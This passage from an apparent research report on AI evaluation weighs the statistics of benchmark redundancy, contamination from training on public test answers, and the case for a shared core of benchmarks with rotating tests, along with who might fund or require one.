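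Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that two factors are enough. Two factors explain over 90% of the variation in the largest blocks of their matrix with no missing scores, but this evidence is limited because those blocks are small. Two factors also predict hidden scores best, but that result reflects the amount of data as well as the number of abilities. Each extra factor requires estimating another 217 numbers, one for each model and one for each benchmark. Seven factors would require estimating 1,519 numbers from 2,604 scores, so a program could predict better with two even if all seven were real.

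Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains only four models, and with so few, even four unrelated benchmarks would produce a first factor that explained about 60%. The newer models also scored near the maximum on some of these tests, which left less real variation to detect. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

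The smaller factors can still decide which model ranks first. Jason Wang randomly split 12 benchmarks into two sets of six 500 times, and in 92% of the splits the two sets had different top models. This shows that the top rank is unstable, but it doesn't prove that the leaders have different strengths, because noise alone would produce different winners fairly often among 148 closely matched models. The difference between an early model and a current one would still appear in almost any split.

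### Duplicate benchmarks in an average

When several benchmarks measure the same ability, an average gives that ability extra weight. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, a study of 51 models and 12 benchmarks, found two pairs of benchmarks that ranked the models in nearly the same order. RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place, which both ask a model to point to a place in an image, had a rank correlation of 0.86. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which ask about things like relative position and depth, had a correlation of 0.88. The average correlation among all 12 benchmarks was 0.49.

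The researchers replaced each pair with the average of its two scores, which reduced the 12 columns to ten, and ranked the 51 models again. Twenty-two moved three or more places. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight, while GPT-4o rose nine and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight. The models that rose were relatively weak at pointing, which had counted twice in the original ranking.

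The two pointing benchmarks probably caused most of the movement. Their scores have standard deviations of 18 and 20 points, compared with 8 and 6 for the other pair, so they affect an ordinary average much more. Rescaling each benchmark's scores to the same standard deviation before averaging would remove that imbalance, but the average would still count pointing twice.

The ECI has this problem too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers were the same. Fitting the theory to individual questions would avoid this, but many developers publish only total scores.

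Averaging two tests of the same ability measures that ability more precisely, so merging a pair keeps a benefit that deleting one test would lose. But the new ranking isn't automatically the right one. A company that builds warehouse robots may want pointing tests to make up a sixth of the total score, and it can choose that weight itself instead of letting it depend on how many pointing tests researchers happened to publish.

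## Should evaluators concentrate on fewer benchmarks?

Evaluators would probably gain more from running a small common set of benchmarks on every model, and from sharing their records, than from cutting the number of benchmarks. Having only a few benchmarks would make models easier to compare, but evaluators would learn less about minority languages, specialized work and new dangers. Developers would also have more reason to train on the answers.

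### The case for pooling effort

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists fragmented and inconsistent benchmarks among the structural flaws of AI evaluation. The argument for concentrating on fewer has four premises:

1. Evaluators have limited budgets.
2. To compare two models directly, evaluators need tests that both have taken.
3. Checking a benchmark costs the same however many people use it, so more users can share the cost.
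4. Results are a public good. Anyone can use them after publication, so no single evaluator has enough reason to pay for them.

If all four are true, evaluators working separately will run too few models on too many tests, and they would do better to agree on a shorter list.

Budgets are tightest for outsiders who test agents. Hugging Face estimates that running six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI made a cheaper version of that test because many groups couldn't afford the full one. Evaluation is still a small expense for a developer that spends $50 million or more on training a model. Cutting benchmarks frees money for the remaining ones only when the same people pay for both. If a hospital drops its plan for a test of medical Spanish, for example, it won't spend the money on running more models through a mathematics test.

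Models have to be tested on the same benchmarks to be compared directly, although statistical linking can partly make up for missing overlap. But sharing benchmarks isn't enough. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model, benchmark and type of test procedure. In most cases the scores agreed closely, but in 47 they differed by at least five points, and in 18 of those by at least ten. The model CROMA scored 30.1 on one benchmark in one paper and 62.2 in another, and the papers don't give enough detail to explain the gap. Researchers would therefore have to agree on an evaluation harness as well as a list of benchmarks.

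The premise about checking is sound arithmetic. If experts charge $60,000 to check every answer in a benchmark, three users would pay $20,000 each and 60 users would pay $1,000 each. However, the cost recurs. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how a benchmark loses value over time. They write an item's power to separate the best models as

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

- θ is the item's difficulty.
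- c is the ability of the best models.
- φ is a function that is highest when difficulty and ability match.
- z, between 0 and 1, is how predictable the item has become, for instance because it is in the models' training data.

As models improve, old items become too easy, and writing harder ones requires rarer and more expensive experts. Heavy use probably also raises z, so a popular benchmark may need replacing sooner than an obscure one.

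Esposito and Zhang use the same model to argue that private producers spend too little on keeping benchmarks valid. Society would be best off if they kept spending until another dollar added only a dollar of value. But a producer that receives only part of the value stops earlier. If it receives half, and the value grows with the square root of spending, it will spend a quarter of the ideal amount.

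This conclusion follows if producers receive only part of the value, which is plausible. But researchers clearly have reasons to build new benchmarks. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations according to *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, although it never got beyond a preprint. Repeating someone else's test or rechecking an old answer key brings much less recognition. The public-good argument therefore supports paying for runs, checks and upkeep, but it doesn't establish that there are too many benchmarks.

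### Three proposals that people often combine

People who want to pool effort may mean any of three things:

- **Fewer benchmarks:** researchers build fewer tests, and evaluators stop running many of the existing ones.
- **A common core:** every model takes a few agreed tests, and evaluators remain free to run others.
- **Shared records:** evaluators run whatever they like and publish the results in one format.

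The best statistical argument for using fewer benchmarks is that many rank models similarly. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes shared software for testing agents, starts with 54 benchmarks and selects them one at a time, always adding the one least correlated with those already chosen. After 12 selections, every remaining benchmark has a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. The paper concludes that about a dozen well-chosen benchmarks are enough for evaluators with tight budgets.

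That may be too few. When two rankings have a correlation of 0.7, each explains only about half the variation in the other. The selection method also favours noisy benchmarks, because random scores don't correlate with anything. One of its first choices was the programming test LiveCodeBench. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a new model, puts LiveCodeBench below its threshold for measurement quality, so some of the test's apparent independence may be noise.

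InfiX-V1's developers used LiveCodeBench anyway. They chose 23 benchmarks from a pool of 44, and four of the 23, including GPQA Diamond, were below their quality threshold. They kept these four because leaving them out would have made their model hard to compare with others, and they warn against reading much into small differences on them. A developer acting alone can't easily abandon a weak but popular test, so even dropping benchmarks requires coordination.

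In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Isaac Corley and eight co-authors argue that every paper in their field should report results on shared core benchmarks that suit the model's inputs and intended uses, plus further tests for whatever is new about the model. They call the field's scattered testing "a coordination failure, not a fault of any individual lab". Their checklist for reviewers asks for at least three core benchmarks.

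Jason Wang also recommends a permanent core of tests, with others in rotation. In Wang's data on 12 benchmarks, seven were enough to capture 90% of the variation among the better models. An algorithm for choosing them nearly always included MuSR, GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU. But seven benchmarks chosen at random preserved the ranking of later models about as well as the algorithm's seven. For comparing general ability, it may therefore matter more that everyone runs the same tests than which tests they run. Being chosen by the algorithm also doesn't mean that a test is still worth running. GSM8K and MMLU are old, and reviewers have found errors in both.

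Shared records, such as the Every Eval Ever archive, require the least agreement among evaluators because nobody has to change which tests they run. They can save evaluators from paying to run the same test twice, but they don't get more models tested on the same benchmarks. If ten teams each test a different model on a different benchmark, even a complete archive of their results won't let anyone compare two models directly.

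### Training on the answers

A popular public test gives developers a reason to train on its answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this could raise a very weak model's score. It used six small, outdated models, with 23 million to 220 million parameters, and HELM-lite, a ten-scenario version of HELM whose questions and answers are public.

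They first trained each model on the test set of a single scenario. After training on the MMLU answers, a 69-million-parameter version of the model BART scored 89.7% on that test, higher than any model on the leaderboard. It scored below 3% on each of the other nine scenarios.

They then trained models on nine test sets and held out the tenth. These are some of the results for two versions of BART when the held-out scenario was OpenBookQA, a set of science questions:

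| Scenario | Best score on the leaderboard | BART, 69 million parameters | BART, 23 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9 | 88.5 | 82.8 |
| LegalBench (law) | 75.7 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| WMT 2014 (translation) | 26.2 | 73.8 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| MATH | 92.0 | 93.5 | 84.3 |
| OpenBookQA (held out) | 97.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The larger version beat the HELM leaderboard's best score on all nine scenarios in its training data. Hasan and colleagues compared the models' scores with those on the public leaderboard on 1 May 2025, but didn't submit the models to HELM.

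Hiding one test would not have protected a leaderboard that ranks models by average score. Even with a zero on OpenBookQA, the larger BART averages about 84 over the ten scenarios, while a hypothetical model that matched the leaderboard's best score on every scenario would average only about 77.

Hasan and colleagues deliberately created a worst case, so their results show what is possible, not what developers usually do. Developers can train on an obscure public test as easily as on a popular one, but a popular test offers a bigger reward for cheating, and more copies of its questions are likely to get into training data by accident.

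The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against fully public tests than against concentration. Hasan and colleagues recommend adding private or regularly changing tests. Esposito and Zhang want pools of protected questions, with public rules for how the organizers write and use those questions. Such pools are expensive to maintain, which is a reason to share the cost.

Keeping questions secret also requires trusting whoever holds them. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, point out that OpenAI secretly funded the FrontierMath benchmark before using it to promote its model o3, and that its promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept that promise.

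### Who decides what matters

Whoever picks a small core of benchmarks decides which abilities developers will compete on. Branford and Kraft argue that the current benchmark culture already harms smaller laboratories and marginalized users. They cite a study of 20 question-answering datasets, which found that several overrepresented men and Western places and that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones.

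Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, found that three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks they studied. That figure is approximate because a language model inferred where the benchmarks' authors worked. Unlike Branford and Kraft, they see benefits in this concentration, because shared reference points make results easier to compare, but they acknowledge that early choices can become hard to change. In their simulation, a faster supply of new benchmarks made influence less concentrated, but a sudden rush could make coordination harder for a while.

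A narrow set of tests can influence which methods researchers develop. Eriksson and colleagues discuss an argument by Koch and Peterson that accuracy benchmarks helped deep learning displace other approaches after about 2014, because deep-learning models improve reliably with scale. Deep learning might have become dominant anyway, since it also led to useful products. But researchers whose methods are slow to improve on the core tests will find it harder to publish, even if those methods are better at something else. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that having many benchmarks carries the opposite risk, cherry-picking.

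Dropping a benchmark because its overall ranking resembles another's could remove the only test of a language. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages and found that 36% of the languages, or about 79, appeared in only one benchmark. Translating the core benchmarks wouldn't fully solve this because, as *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) points out, translated versions of tests like MMLU still ask about Western knowledge.

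Having many benchmarks hasn't led to broad language coverage either, since 165 of the 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* are only in English. Tests in other languages need dedicated funding.

In *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) call for many more benchmarks for Latin America. They give the example of a pest-identification model, trained on European or North American images, that gives plausible but wrong answers about a Colombian coffee crop. Without a local test, nobody would notice the errors. They propose publishing such tests on a shared hub, LatamBoard, with standard procedures and open results. This would pool effort while increasing the number of benchmarks.

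Evaluators also need new tests for new dangers before experts can agree on a standard. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for well-understood risks in predetermined ways, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A committee choosing a core set of benchmarks would naturally draw on the 170. If it also chose the whole set at once to suit the best current models, the benchmarks might become saturated at about the same time.

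Corley and colleagues accept that a fixed core can narrow research and reward training for the test. They therefore propose updating it in numbered versions, adding test data from new places and dates, and leaving room for new tasks.

### A core with rotating tests

Suppose there are ten models, A to J, and 20 benchmarks. Evaluators can pay to test 100 of the 200 model-benchmark pairs, or ten benchmarks per model.

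If each of the ten models takes ten of the 20 tests at random, two models share 10 × 10/20 = 5 tests on average, but about four of the 45 pairs will share three or fewer. There will almost certainly be no test that all ten models have taken.

Now suppose instead that every model takes Tests 1 to 4, and the evaluators assign the other six tests in advance:

| Model | Core | Rotating tests |
|---|---|---|
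| A | 1–4 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 20 |
| B | 1–4 | 5, 6, 11, 12, 13, 20 |
| C | 1–4 | 5, 7, 11, 15, 16, 17 |
| D | 1–4 | 5, 8, 12, 15, 18, 19 |
| E | 1–4 | 6, 7, 13, 16, 18, 19 |
| F | 1–4 | 6, 9, 14, 15, 17, 18 |
| G | 1–4 | 10, 12, 14, 17, 19, 20 |
| H | 1–4 | 8, 9, 11, 13, 17, 19 |
| I | 1–4 | 8, 10, 11, 14, 16, 18 |
| J | 1–4 | 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16 |

Every pair shares the four core tests and one or two others. For example, A and B also share Tests 6 and 20. Thirty-nine pairs share six tests in total, and the other six pairs share five.

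The next table compares these two plans with a third, in which all ten models take the same ten tests. The standard errors use the illustrative values from the fourth section, with 100 items per benchmark.

| | Random tests | Core and rotation | Same ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with any scores | usually 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Average shared coverage | 5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| Lowest shared coverage of any pair | usually 2 or 3 | 5 | 10 |
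| Benchmarks that all ten models take | almost always 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Standard error of the general gap for the worst-covered pair | 4.8 to 5.9 points | 3.7 points | 2.6 points |

The core raises the average overlap only slightly. Its main benefits are that every pair of models shares at least a few tests and that evaluators can rank all ten models on the same four benchmarks. Giving every model the same ten tests is even better for measuring the general gap, but evaluators then learn nothing from the other ten benchmarks. Little would be lost if those were near-duplicates of the ten used, but the loss would be large if they were the only tests of Swahili or of a new kind of cyberattack.

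Rotation also helps detect models that have trained on the core tests. A model that scores very well on Tests 1 to 4 but badly on its other six would look suspicious, as BART did on OpenBookQA. Organizers could choose the rotating tests at random after a model's release, so that its developer couldn't prepare for them or pick the ones that flatter the model most. They could also replace one core test at a time, running the old and new versions together for a while so that scores stay comparable.

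The main drawback is that only three or four models take each rotating test, which is too few to rank all ten models on that test or to study how it relates to other tests. A company that cares mainly about Test 12 would have to pay for the six missing runs.

### Who could require or fund a core

Governments have begun to run their own tests, but outside evaluators can't adopt these as a shared core of benchmarks if they can't see them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, unveiled in July, will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Sherri Wang, 2026) reported that the document, the metrics and the starting date hadn't been disclosed.

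Chinese authorities are building a safety benchmark too, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. If developers in each country took only their own government's tests, American and Chinese models would have no official scores in common. An international body could prevent that. The International Network, whose members include the United States but not China, met in Seoul in July, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It has completed its first guidance on best practice, but a common core of tests would also require agreement on which ones to run.

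A government has more leverage over models it helps pay for. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers who receive substantial public computing support in India should have to publish a minimum set of scores. They would also have to disclose the benchmark version, harness and prompts, and independent evaluators would check some of the results.

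Conferences can set conditions for academic researchers. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS already requires researchers who submit datasets to its evaluation track to make them available with machine-readable descriptions. It could also ask for core scores, or for records in a shared format. Corley and colleagues want conferences to treat their recommendations as default expectations rather than a pass-or-fail rule, because some teams can't afford every run. Conferences have little influence over companies that announce their models in blog posts.

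Large developers could most easily pay for a core set of benchmarks. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access, but asks how to make sure the results are useful. A shared list of tests would be one way, provided that the companies couldn't choose the tests or withhold bad scores.

Esposito and Zhang therefore favour independent governance with lasting public or quasi-public funding. That funding would have to cover upkeep as well as the launch, since the Stanford and Princeton teams both stopped adding new models to their leaderboards. Daniel and colleagues have not solved this problem for LatamBoard, and say there is no shared answer yet on who will maintain the tests or pay for the computing.
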